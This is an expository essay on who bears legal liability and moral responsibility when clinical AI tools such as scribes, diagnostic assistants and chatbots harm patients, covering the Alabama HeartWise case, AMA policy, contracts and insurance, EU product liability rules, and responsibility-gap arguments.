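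When a patient consults a chatbot directly, no doctor is involved. Saved messages make it easy to prove what the chatbot wrote, but the patient must also show that she would have acted differently without it. In Bean and colleagues' trial, people who used an LLM made decisions that were neither better nor clearly worse than those of people who used other sources, so the average user has weak evidence that the chatbot made a difference. A particular user may have strong evidence, for example if she wrote that she was about to call an ambulance and the chatbot replied that an appointment the next day would do.

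If she never mentioned ibuprofen, the company would also argue that she was partly at fault. A court might then reduce her damages or, in a few American states, reject her claim. Her lawyer could answer that a product meant for describing symptoms should ask about medicines, since Breda and colleagues found that the same model was more accurate when it led the interview.

### A heart screening tool in Alabama

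Few courts have ruled on harm from diagnostic software. The Alabama Supreme Court did so in May 2023, in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (No. SC-2022-0847). The software had no LLM and took no part in a conversation, but the relationship between vendor, clinic and patient was much like the one behind a diagnostic assistant today.

In August 2015, Joshua Sampson, 29, went to a clinic in Albertville to find out whether he had the inherited heart defect his father had recently died of. The clinic ran up to 31 tests under licence from HeartWise, a Texas company. Clinic staff took the measurements and sent them to HeartWise, whose software compared them with set thresholds and returned a report marking each result as normal or abnormal.

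The report put Sampson's heart ultrasound data in the normal range. HeartWise had received only the measurements, and one of the clinic's doctors testified that nobody interpreted the images before Sampson died. According to his mother, a nurse practitioner reviewed the report with him and told him in effect that he was healthy. He collapsed and died less than three weeks later. A private autopsy found hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a different inherited disease that thickens the heart muscle.

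His widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors. A lower court ruled for all of them before trial, and she appealed. The case is often reduced to its licence terms. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports that the developer escaped liability because the agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. The agreement did say that the clinic "retains final decision-making authority with respect to patient care", but the opinion gives several reasons for rejecting the negligence claim against HeartWise:

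- Under the agreement, HeartWise's job was to supply the software, enter the data correctly and return the report. Interpreting the tests and referring the patient to a specialist were the doctors' job.
- The widow's complaint was about interpretation and diagnosis. She did not allege that HeartWise had entered data wrongly or used inaccurate thresholds, and had no evidence of either.
- She argued on appeal that HeartWise had designed the programme badly, but her complaint had not said so and her experts did not support it.
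- Her claims concerned medical care, and both sides agreed that Alabama's medical liability law did not apply to HeartWise.

One of her own experts, a cardiologist, weakened her case the most. He testified that the programme suited people in their fifties, that a 29-year-old should never have gone through it, and that he blamed the clinic rather than HeartWise.

HeartWise remained in the case, however, because the court revived a fraud claim over its advertising. The court reasoned that a jury could find that the company's website had helped persuade Sampson to go to the clinic. The brochure in evidence promised to eliminate "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis". The judges did not decide whether HeartWise's advertising was false, and one of them would have dismissed the fraud claim for lack of evidence that Sampson had relied on it. The court also sent the negligence claims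 against the clinic and the doctors back to the lower court, because these defendants had never asked for judgment on them. No claim had yet been decided at trial.

Courts might apply the same reasoning to AI scribes and diagnostic assistants. The court accepted that a material mistake in a report could foreseeably injure a patient, and it held HeartWise responsible for correct data entry and accurate thresholds. A scribe vendor is responsible for recording what people said. A patient who could prove that the software omitted her symptom would therefore be alleging that the vendor failed at its own task, which Sampson's widow did not allege against HeartWise. The developer of an assistant that proposes diagnoses would find it harder than HeartWise did to argue that diagnosis was entirely someone else's job, even though its contract would certainly say that. Courts in other states are not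 bound by this reasoning.

Marketing claims may matter more in practice. A company can write a careful licence for clinics and still promise too much on its website. If a clinic hears "clinically accurate notes" in a sales pitch but reads "may contain errors, always review" in the contract, a patient's lawyer will want to see both descriptions.

The case also helps explain why decisions are scarce. Sampson died in October 2015, his widow sued in 2017, and the appeal ended in 2023 without a trial. At that pace, an appeal decision on an injury from 2024, when ambient scribes were spreading through American clinics, would arrive in the early 2030s. Many claims settle in private and leave no precedent. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible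 for what it does. He was speaking of AI in general, but medicine is unusual in having a licensed professional between the product and the person it harms.

### Contracts and insurance

A contract between a vendor and a clinic can't take away the patient's right to sue, because she never signed it. But it can define which tasks belonged to the vendor, as in Alabama, and determine who finally pays.

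A contract can shift the cost of an award from the vendor to the clinic, usually through an indemnification clause, in which one party promises to cover the other's losses. Suppose a court awards a patient $1 million and holds the vendor 60% responsible and the clinic 40%. If the clinic has agreed to indemnify the vendor, it must reimburse the vendor's $600,000 and ends up paying the whole award. A clause that caps the vendor's liability at a year's subscription fees has a similar effect when the clinic seeks reimbursement from the vendor. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association has targeted vendors' indemnification clauses.

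A large hospital group can negotiate such terms, but a doctor who downloads a scribe usually accepts them with a click. Derksen and colleagues surveyed GPs and found that only 26% of current scribe users had one that their practice had commissioned, so in most cases probably no lawyer had read the terms for the doctor.

A malpractice policy normally covers negligent care, but many policies exclude liability that the doctor has taken on by contract. A doctor who clicks "accept" on an indemnity may therefore have agreed to pay for the vendor's errors without insurance cover. Coverage may also be in doubt when a doctor uses a tool outside its intended purpose. In the same survey, about one in eleven scribe users asked the software for help with clinical decisions, which an insurer might treat differently from dictating a note.

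W. Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, and his co-authors advised doctors to check with their malpractice insurers before relying on AI and to press for rigorous vetting of outside products before purchase, according to AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*. Doctors can ask insurers specifically whether their policy covers an error in an AI-drafted note, a diagnosis the software suggested, and an indemnity owed to a vendor.

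### What the doctors' association wants

On 29 October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) published a framework that divides responsibility for clinical AI among doctors, developers and the organisations that deploy it. The AMA argues that doctors should not be expected to stand between AI and patient harm when much of the development and deployment is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

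Two weeks later the association adopted a firmer policy. According to Bettelheim, it calls for:

- federal and state laws protecting doctors from liability when an AI product injures a patient although the doctor used it as intended
- a legal duty on AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance data
- responsibility for hospitals, health systems, insurers and technology vendors when they require the use of a particular AI product and it causes a harmful error

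An earlier AMA policy quoted by Nashville Medical News already held that whoever mandates the use of AI must bear the liability, and that developers of autonomous diagnostic systems must accept liability for misdiagnosis. The new element is a push for protective legislation.

The association gives the example of a system that makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, which the doctor may be unable to check. Several failures in the evidence fit this description, such as a summary that turns a passing suspicion into a prominent possibility. The association's argument is weaker for errors a doctor could have caught by asking one more question.

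The effect of the protection depends on the meaning of "as intended". Scribe vendors intend doctors to review every draft before signing it. If the protection covers only doctors who did so, it would change little, because a doctor who reviewed the draft carefully was probably not negligent in the first place. If it covers anyone who used the product for the right kind of task, doctors would have less reason to read the note. Legislators would have to choose between these versions, and it is unclear from reports of the policy which one the association prefers.

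The rule for mandates creates better incentives because a hospital that requires a tool can choose, test and replace it, which its doctors cannot do. But hospitals rarely need to order doctors to use a tool. A manager can shorten appointments on the assumption that everyone uses an AI scribe, without ever making the scribe officially mandatory.

Compulsory insurance for developers would ensure that an injured patient can collect compensation even if a small company goes bankrupt. It could also reward safety, because insurers charge more for products that generate claims. Insurers have little claims history so far, so early premiums might reflect their caution more than the quality of the product, and that would burden small companies most.

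The AMA's positions are also in tension with each other. In June 2026 it adopted policies that AI should assist doctors and never decide for them, and that physicians should oversee any use of AI in patient care. One speaker on an AMA panel, quoted by Medical Economics, told doctors that they are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes". An association can reasonably want its members to make the final decision and others to pay for errors that its members could not have caught, but it is harder to claim full authority over a decision and only partial responsibility for it.

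### The developers' case

Developers also have a serious argument against being liable for every wrong suggestion. They can't examine the patient and don't know what the doctor already suspects. A general assistant answers a wide range of questions, and some answers will be wrong however well the company builds it. If a developer had to pay for every error, it would raise its prices, hedge each answer until it was useless, or leave medicine. Patients would then avoid the risk but lose the benefit, which in the Madrid trial was about one more correct list of diagnoses for every eight difficult consultations.

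The industry makes this case mostly about regulation. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to generative AI and avoid imposing monitoring duties that ignore a product's actual risk, according to Bettelheim. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce has warned that badly designed rules could delay access. Neither position commits the groups' members to a view on lawsuits, but a company that faces light regulation and light liability risks only its reputation if its product harms a patient.

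Provider groups reply that the makers know their products best. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that these groups used the FDA's consultation to lobby for makers to be responsible for safety and performance. Bettelheim adds that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor the systems, because outsiders have trouble finding flaws in them. This argument is convincing for recurring errors. Fox and colleagues found that one scribe left out the diagnosis in 22 consultations, a pattern that its vendor could detect and fix once for every customer. The argument is less convincing for the choice of tool for a given patient, which the expert in the Alabama case blamed.

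A rough calculation shows why the type of error matters. In a 1947 case, the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a precaution is due when it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. In an invented example, a scribe writes 10 million notes a year, and one fixable fault causes $50,000 of harm in one note out of every 100,000.

100 harms × $50,000 = $5 million a year

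If the vendor can remove the fault for $200,000, it plainly should. Now take one doctor who signs 4,000 notes a year. The doctor's expected share of the harm is:

4,000 ÷ 100,000 × $50,000 = $2,000 a year

Spending an extra minute reviewing each note would take about 67 hours, worth $10,000 at $150 an hour, and would prevent perhaps half the harm, or $1,000. The extra review may still be worthwhile because it catches other errors too. But making the vendor pay for this error would lead to the repair, while making the doctor pay would not, and would add little extra care.

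When a question goes unasked, by contrast, the doctor can more easily prevent the error. Asking the woman with the sore knee about painkillers takes her doctor a few seconds, and no change to a scribe would have the same effect, since a scribe can only record what people say.

### The case for keeping the signing doctor liable

The traditional arrangement has the advantage of being simple. The patient knows who treated her, the doctor has insurance, and a court can judge the doctor's conduct without examining how a model works. If the law let doctors blame the software, patients would need evidence about training data and product versions, which few can afford to gather. Liability also gives doctors a reason to check the software's output, and they are often the last people able to catch a mistake.

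This incentive works only on errors that doctors can catch in the time available. Clinicians in *CARE* needed about 11 minutes per document, and the threat of liability does not give more time to a doctor who has one minute per note. It may instead lead to defensive medicine, meaning tests and paperwork that protect the doctor more than the patient. Madeira and colleagues cite a survey of 254 Italian psychiatrists, most of whom reported practising defensively under perceived legal pressure. The survey covered psychiatry in general, so it can't show how doctors respond to liability for AI.

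If the doctor is an employee, liability extends to the employer, which sets the length of appointments. It extends to the vendor only if the contract lets the clinic recover the money, and indemnification clauses often require the clinic to cover the vendor instead. Madeira and colleagues therefore propose dividing responsibility according to who controlled the risk and could have prevented it. Clinicians would be responsible for judgement about the patient, developers for design and foreseeable misuse, and organisations for procurement, training and monitoring.

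Their scheme fits the calculation above better than any rule that puts all the liability on one party. But it would be expensive for patients, who would have to investigate three defendants, each with a reason to blame the other two. A $30,000 claim would not cover the cost of the experts. Rules that make evidence easier to obtain could reduce this problem, and some are about to take effect in the European Union for defective products.

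### New product rules in the European Union

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces rules from 1985 and states that software, including AI, is a product, a question that still divides American courts. A patient can claim from the maker without proving carelessness. If the maker is outside the EU, the patient can claim from the importer or the maker's representative. The Directive also covers medically recognised psychological harm, which Madeira and colleagues consider important for patients harmed by a mental health chatbot.

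She must still prove that she suffered damage, that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. As Madeira and colleagues explain, the Directive makes this easier in three ways:

- If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, in proportion to the case.
- The court can presume a defect if the company fails to disclose that evidence, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.
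- Once she has established a defect, the court can presume that it caused the damage if damage of that kind is a likely result.

Suppose a scribe left ibuprofen out of the knee patient's note and her next doctor prescribed more of the drug. She could ask for the logs that show what the software recorded and what it wrote. If the vendor refused without good reason, the court could presume a defect. The vendor may rebut any of these presumptions with its own evidence.

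It is still hard to say what counts as a defect. The test is the safety that people are entitled to expect, and scribes come with a warning that they make mistakes and that the doctor must check their notes. A vendor will argue that nobody is entitled to expect a perfect draft. The patient will answer that she never saw the warning, and that it is a poor substitute for a feature that flags omissions from the note.

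Under the Directive, a contract can't limit the maker's liability to the injured person. A licence between vendor and hospital therefore couldn't bar the patient's claim, though it could govern how the two divide the compensation between them. A clause like the one in Alabama could still help a European developer argue that its product only informs doctors.

The Directive does not cover a patient whose doctor ignored a correct suggestion, or whose hospital used a sound tool badly, because neither case involves a defective product. The European Commission had proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence and let courts presume that a breach of duty had influenced the AI's output. In its 2025 work programme, the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal because it foresaw no agreement. Claims against doctors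 and hospitals therefore still depend on each country's own malpractice law.

The new rules apply based on when a product went on sale, not when the injury happened, so a patient harmed in 2027 by a scribe on sale since 2025 would normally have to use the older rules. But software rarely stays the same for two years. The Directive's preamble treats a product that an update has substantially modified as newly placed on the market, so a vendor that replaces the model behind its scribe next spring may bring the whole product under the new rules.

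## The accountability gap

Saying that someone is responsible for a harm can mean that they caused it, deserve blame for it, owe the patient an explanation, or must pay compensation. A court can order a hospital or a company to pay an injured patient without deciding who deserves blame, and the patient may never learn how the mistake happened. Under the EU's new product liability rules, the vendor of an AI scribe can owe compensation even if everyone who worked on the scribe was careful.

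### Causing, blame, explanation and payment

In one version of the knee patient's story, she mentions the ibuprofen and the dark stools, the AI scribe leaves both out of the note, and her doctor signs it. Months later a colleague relies on the note and prescribes another anti-inflammatory drug, and her stomach bleeds badly. The scribe, both doctors and the manager who set the length of appointments all contributed. A faulty tool can cause harm just as a person can, but blame requires that someone did wrong, and possibly nobody did. A careful doctor might have missed the gap in the note, and the colleague had good reason to trust a signed record.

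A person can also owe an explanation without deserving blame. *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* (Giubilini, 2025) illustrates this with the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The family can still expect an apology and an account of what happened. Giubilini draws on the philosopher Maximilian Kiener, who holds that people owe an explanation when they caused a harm they had an obligation to prevent. Someone who opens a door and breaks a vase behind it had no such obligation and owes nothing. Doctors have a professional obligation to protect patients from harm, so the doctor who signed the note owes the knee patient an explanation, even if most doctors would have missed the omission.

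The doctor can explain only part of what happened, though. They know how carefully they read the note, but not why the software left out the dark stools. The vendor may be able to find out, but it has no direct relationship with the patient and may not know she exists.

It is easier to arrange payment than to assign blame, because an employer or insurer can pay without having done anything wrong. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, treat moral accountability and legal liability as separate, since either can exist without the other. Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, argue that payment alone is not enough. A lawsuit harms a clinician professionally and personally even if the employer pays, and a company that never bears the cost of its errors has no reason to make its product safer than profit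 requires. Regulators can also strike off a bad doctor, but no professional body does the same to software companies.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers commonly hold that a person is to blame for an action only if they had control over it and understood it and its likely consequences well enough. Losing control through recklessness is no excuse, and neither is ignorance that comes from negligence.

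Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines can leave nobody who meets these conditions. With ordinary products, the instructions transfer control from the maker to the user. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. This arrangement fails for a machine that keeps learning after its sale, because neither maker nor user can predict what it will do. One of Matthias's examples is software that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images. Its designers accepted more false alarms so that it would rarely miss a cancer, which was a sensible choice even though a false alarm can hurt a patient badly. An expert could check every result, but the software is meant for places without one. When an accident is nobody's fault, Matthias notes, society spreads the cost through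 insurance and taxes.

This argument only partly fits today's clinical tools. The model behind a scribe generally changes when the company updates it, not from one patient to the next, so the company can test what it sells. No one can predict a particular omission from these tests, and Matthias thought statistical forecasts were useless for assigning responsibility because they don't rule out errors. But a company whose tests show that several notes in every hundred omit something important can foresee that some patients will be harmed. Smith and colleagues hold people responsible for a harm if they acted freely and could reasonably have foreseen it. Companies freely choose to sell clinical software, so Smith and colleagues want them to share responsibility with clinicians. Clinicians may have less freedom, for example if an official body recommends a tool, the hospital buys it, the insurer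 expects doctors to use it and the patient asks for it.

Habli and colleagues apply the two conditions to AI Clinician, a research system that recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The system uses 48 items from the electronic record and updates its advice every four hours. Some fluid losses are never recorded, so it could recommend more fluid for a patient who is visibly waterlogged. Software that works from conversation can similarly miss visible signs such as pale eyelids.

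The doctor makes the final choice about the fluid, and in that respect meets both conditions. But the doctor had no control over how the system reached its recommendation and may not be able to find out. Habli and colleagues see two bad options. Doctors can work out the answer themselves, in which case the software adds little, or accept the recommendation blindly and give up still more control and knowledge. In practice, doctors can also check a draft without repeating the whole interview, but this catches only some errors, and their signature covers the whole note.

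The table applies the two conditions to the symptoms missing from the knee patient's note.

| Party | Control over the error | Knowledge of the error | What it would be fair to blame them for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Chooses the model, its instructions and the warnings, but is absent from the visit | Can measure how often the product omits things, but not which notes are wrong | Selling a product with a known fault it could have fixed |
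| Health system | Chooses the product, the length of appointments and how long to keep recordings, but can't change the model | Little, unless it audits notes | Choosing a poor tool, or leaving no time for review |
| Physician | Can correct the note or ask again, if time allows | Heard the patient, but may have forgotten, and can't see why the draft omits something | Missing what a reasonable check would have caught |
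| Regulator | Can demand evidence for products that count as devices, but not for others | Knows what makers submit and what people report | Accepting weak evidence, or ignoring reports |
| Patient | Can object if she sees the note, but rarely chooses the software | Knows what she said, but often not which facts matter | Very little |

No one in the table both knew about this omission and had control over it when it happened. Habli and colleagues likewise conclude that no one robustly meets the traditional conditions of accountability for an AI system's decisions. Most of the blame that can still be fairly assigned is for earlier choices, such as how long appointments last. The patient knows best what the note should contain but has almost no control over it.

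### Why the blame falls on the doctor

When an automated system fails, the blame often falls on the person closest to the failure. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. The person protects the system's reputation by absorbing the blame.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off pumps supplying cooling water because they thought there was too much. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the filters that started the chain of failures. Newspapers blamed human error, and the official inquiry also stressed the operators'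 mistakes, although it found systemic problems. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but they acted on wrong information. A signed note that omits a symptom can mislead a doctor as the full tank misled the operators, because nothing in it shows that anything is wrong.

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, apply the idea to medicine and the law. They fear that doctors will absorb unwanted liability from software as a heat sink absorbs unwanted heat from a machine. In England, a hospital normally pays for its employee's negligence, but only after the patient proves the employee was at fault. Proving a defect in opaque software is much harder and more expensive, so patients have good reason to blame the doctor instead.

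Lawton and colleagues also worry about harm to the doctor. Clinicians involved in a serious error can suffer depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress and even suicide. Learning from the mistake often helps them, but a doctor who can't find out why the software failed may learn only to distrust it. Lawton, Porter and Habli wrote both this article and the 2020 one, so the two are not independent support. Lawton's declaration of interests lists him as head of clinical AI at a hospital trust and "a potential liability sink".

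Doctors in several countries expect to be blamed when AI makes mistakes. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025) interviewed 24 cancer doctors for *Perceptions and Attitudes of Chinese Oncologists Toward Endorsing AI-Driven Chatbots*, and most raised liability as a concern. Only seven had ever recommended a chatbot to a patient. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* said that the lack of a legal answer made AI-assisted decisions "feel like standing on sand". There are too few court decisions to tell whether these fears are justified.

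Much of the research also leaves responsibility with the doctor. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found 13 papers that held this view, while two pointed out that vendors, developers and clinical workflow designers increasingly influence the decisions.

### Trainees, laboratories and devices

Some philosophers deny that AI creates a new moral problem. Giubilini presents their argument that doctors already make decisions they can't fully explain, and that choosing an opaque tool is itself a decision a doctor can answer for. Kiener (2025) goes further and argues that many people are responsible for harm caused by AI, so there is an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. Oimann and Tollon argue in *Responsibility gaps and technology* that the debate largely repeats older disagreements about what responsibility is.

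Medicine has also long divided responsibility. When a family doctor orders a haemoglobin test, the laboratory answers for the accuracy of the result, and the doctor answers for ordering the right test and noticing a result that doesn't fit the patient. A senior doctor answers for how well they supervise a trainee. Device makers have to deal with reported failures, and doctors have relied for years on automatic readings of heart tracings without seeing how the software works. Dividing responsibility for a scribe between vendor, hospital and doctor, as Madeira and colleagues propose, would follow the same pattern. If nobody has set up that division yet, institutions are at fault and can correct it.

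This comparison is convincing for opacity and for recurring faults. It is weaker in other respects:

- A haemoglobin test measures one thing, and the laboratory can state its margin of error. A scribe has no agreed error rate, because reviewers disagree about what counts as an error.
- A supervisor can ask a trainee what they were thinking and learn over months where they are weak. A model's account of its reasoning may be wrong, and an update can change its weaknesses overnight.
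- A trainee who harms a patient can feel remorse, apologise and lose their licence. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* argues that software can't bear moral responsibility because it is not conscious and can't make moral choices.
- A doctor who doubts a blood result can order another test, but nobody can repeat the original conversation, and the recording may be gone.

The institutional view therefore works well for payment and for much of the blame, but explanations remain hard to provide. Giubilini points out that people who deny the gap rely on the idea that doctors owe an explanation even when they deserve no blame. A doctor might explain that the software is more accurate on average than the doctor is. Lang and colleagues, cited by Giubilini, reply that this is enough only if using the more accurate tool is all the doctor owes the patient.

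In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher takes the minority position that society should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. His argument concerns choices in which every option involves a moral loss and where a machine could spare a person the burden of choosing. It has little bearing on the knee patient's case, because nobody faced a hard choice about whether to record her symptoms.

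### Harms that nobody reports

Institutions can only assign responsibility for harms they know about, and even then it is sometimes unclear who is responsible. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of research on hospital AI, cites a study in which 12 missed lung clots were discovered but nobody had settled who was responsible for them.

An omitted symptom is much less likely to get that far. Someone must discover that the patient was ill, connect the illness to the earlier visit, find out that she had mentioned the symptom, and file a report that names the scribe. If each step happened half the time, independently of the others, about 6 in 100 harms would be reported (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625). The true shares are unknown and could be much lower. For the knee patient, the third step is the hardest, because the note doesn't mention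 dark stools and the clinic may have deleted the recording.

The signing doctor may be the only person besides the patient who remembers what was omitted. Reporting the omission would mean admitting to a poor review, so a doctor who expects to be blamed for the software's error has a reason to keep quiet. Blaming the doctor therefore also discourages reports that could reveal a fault in the product.

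Omissions are also harder to notice than invented facts, so they will probably be underreported, and a hospital that receives few incident reports may wrongly conclude that its scribe is safe.

Patients may use chatbots without any clinic being involved. Xie and colleagues point out that health systems may not see the advice patients get between visits. Chatbot companies may call this advice "informational" in their terms of service while the chatbot writes in a confident clinical tone.

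### What each proposal would have revealed

Most proposals for closing the gap would improve the records or put someone in charge of them. The table shows how these proposals would work for three errors: a symptom the scribe left out, a question nobody asked, and a correct suggestion the doctor dismissed.

| Proposal | Dropped symptom | Unasked question | Dismissed suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the recording | Revealed, for as long as the recording exists | Revealed if a reviewer knows what to listen for | Usually not revealed |
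| Log what the AI showed and the doctor changed | Revealed only if the draft had the symptom and the doctor deleted it | Revealed only if the AI had suggested the question | Revealed |
| Label who wrote each step | Not revealed, because a missing step has no author | Not revealed | Partly revealed |
| Report incidents | Revealed only if someone notices | Rarely revealed | Revealed if the harm leads to a review |
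| Name an owner in the hospital | Depends on the other records | Depends on the other records | Depends on the other records |
| Tell the patient and show her the note | Revealed if she reads it and notices | Rarely revealed | Not revealed |

Keeping the recording would help most with dropped symptoms. A transcript is a poorer substitute, because the speech recognition may have made the mistake. It is hard to decide how long to keep recordings. A clinic that deletes them after 30 days would no longer have the knee patient's recording when the bleeding came to light months later. But keeping intimate conversations for years is a serious privacy risk, and some patients would say less if they knew about it.

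Logs are less intrusive and would show which version of the software produced a draft, what it suggested and what the doctor did next. Xie and colleagues want clinicians to record risky AI advice, their reason for accepting or rejecting it, and the final plan. In one of their examples, a chatbot recommends that a patient with kidney disease frequently take painkillers like ibuprofen. The doctor is not responsible for the chatbot's reasoning but should check the patient's kidneys and medicines, explain the danger, offer something safer and write this down. If the advice recurs, the hospital can report it to the company.

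A log can also make a doctor easier to blame. It might show that the doctor signed a note after 20 seconds, but not that 15 patients were waiting. A hospital that logs its doctors' behaviour should also keep records of its own decisions on staffing and appointment times.

In *DxDirector*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a diagnostic model that labels each step of its reasoning as the work of the AI or of a physician, and cites medical literature for the AI's steps. To test whether this helps trace errors, they took 1,500 cases that all the models had diagnosed correctly and had another AI model rewrite randomly chosen steps to make them false. A GPT-4o agent then judged whether the physician, the AI or both had caused the misdiagnosis.

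The other models' records mix the physicians' steps with the AI's. Using these records, the AI agent assigning blame recognised 78% to 81% of the physicians' errors but only 49% to 53% of the AI's. When it blamed a physician, it was right only about 60% of the time. It did better with DxDirector's labelled records and no longer favoured the AI. This is some of the first experimental evidence that an unclear record shifts blame towards the doctor, though a hospital investigator might do better than the AI agent.

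A label shows who wrote a step but not who could have prevented an error in it. DxDirector, for example, directs the diagnosis and asks physicians for about three operations per case, such as an examination or a laboratory test. Xu and colleagues want to minimise physicians' involvement and the expertise they need, yet they leave physicians responsible for the final decision. This design takes away much of physicians' control and knowledge but still leaves them with the blame, however clearly the steps are labelled.

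*Beyond the algorithm*, a review of AI ethics in radiology and cancer care, concludes that logs help only alongside clearly assigned roles and oversight by the organisation. A named owner in the hospital would receive reports, commission audits and be the person patients could ask for an explanation. Without the power to change the settings or switch the product off, the owner would only be another person to blame. Habli and colleagues also want the safety case, the developer's documented argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use, to be updated with evidence from real patients, which someone at the hospital has to collect.

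Telling the patient that software drafted the note is easy, but also sending her the note that evening and asking what is missing would help her more. She might well notice that it left out the dark stools. Patients who read less easily, or don't read the language of the note, would benefit less.

A hospital could ask a random sample of patients to let it keep their recordings for a year, and have the owner's team compare them with the signed notes. The team could then find dropped symptoms before anyone was hurt, without relying on patients or chance discoveries, and the hospital could still delete most patients' recordings early. If the team also had a list of standard questions, it might notice that a doctor had never asked a tired, breathless patient about painkillers.
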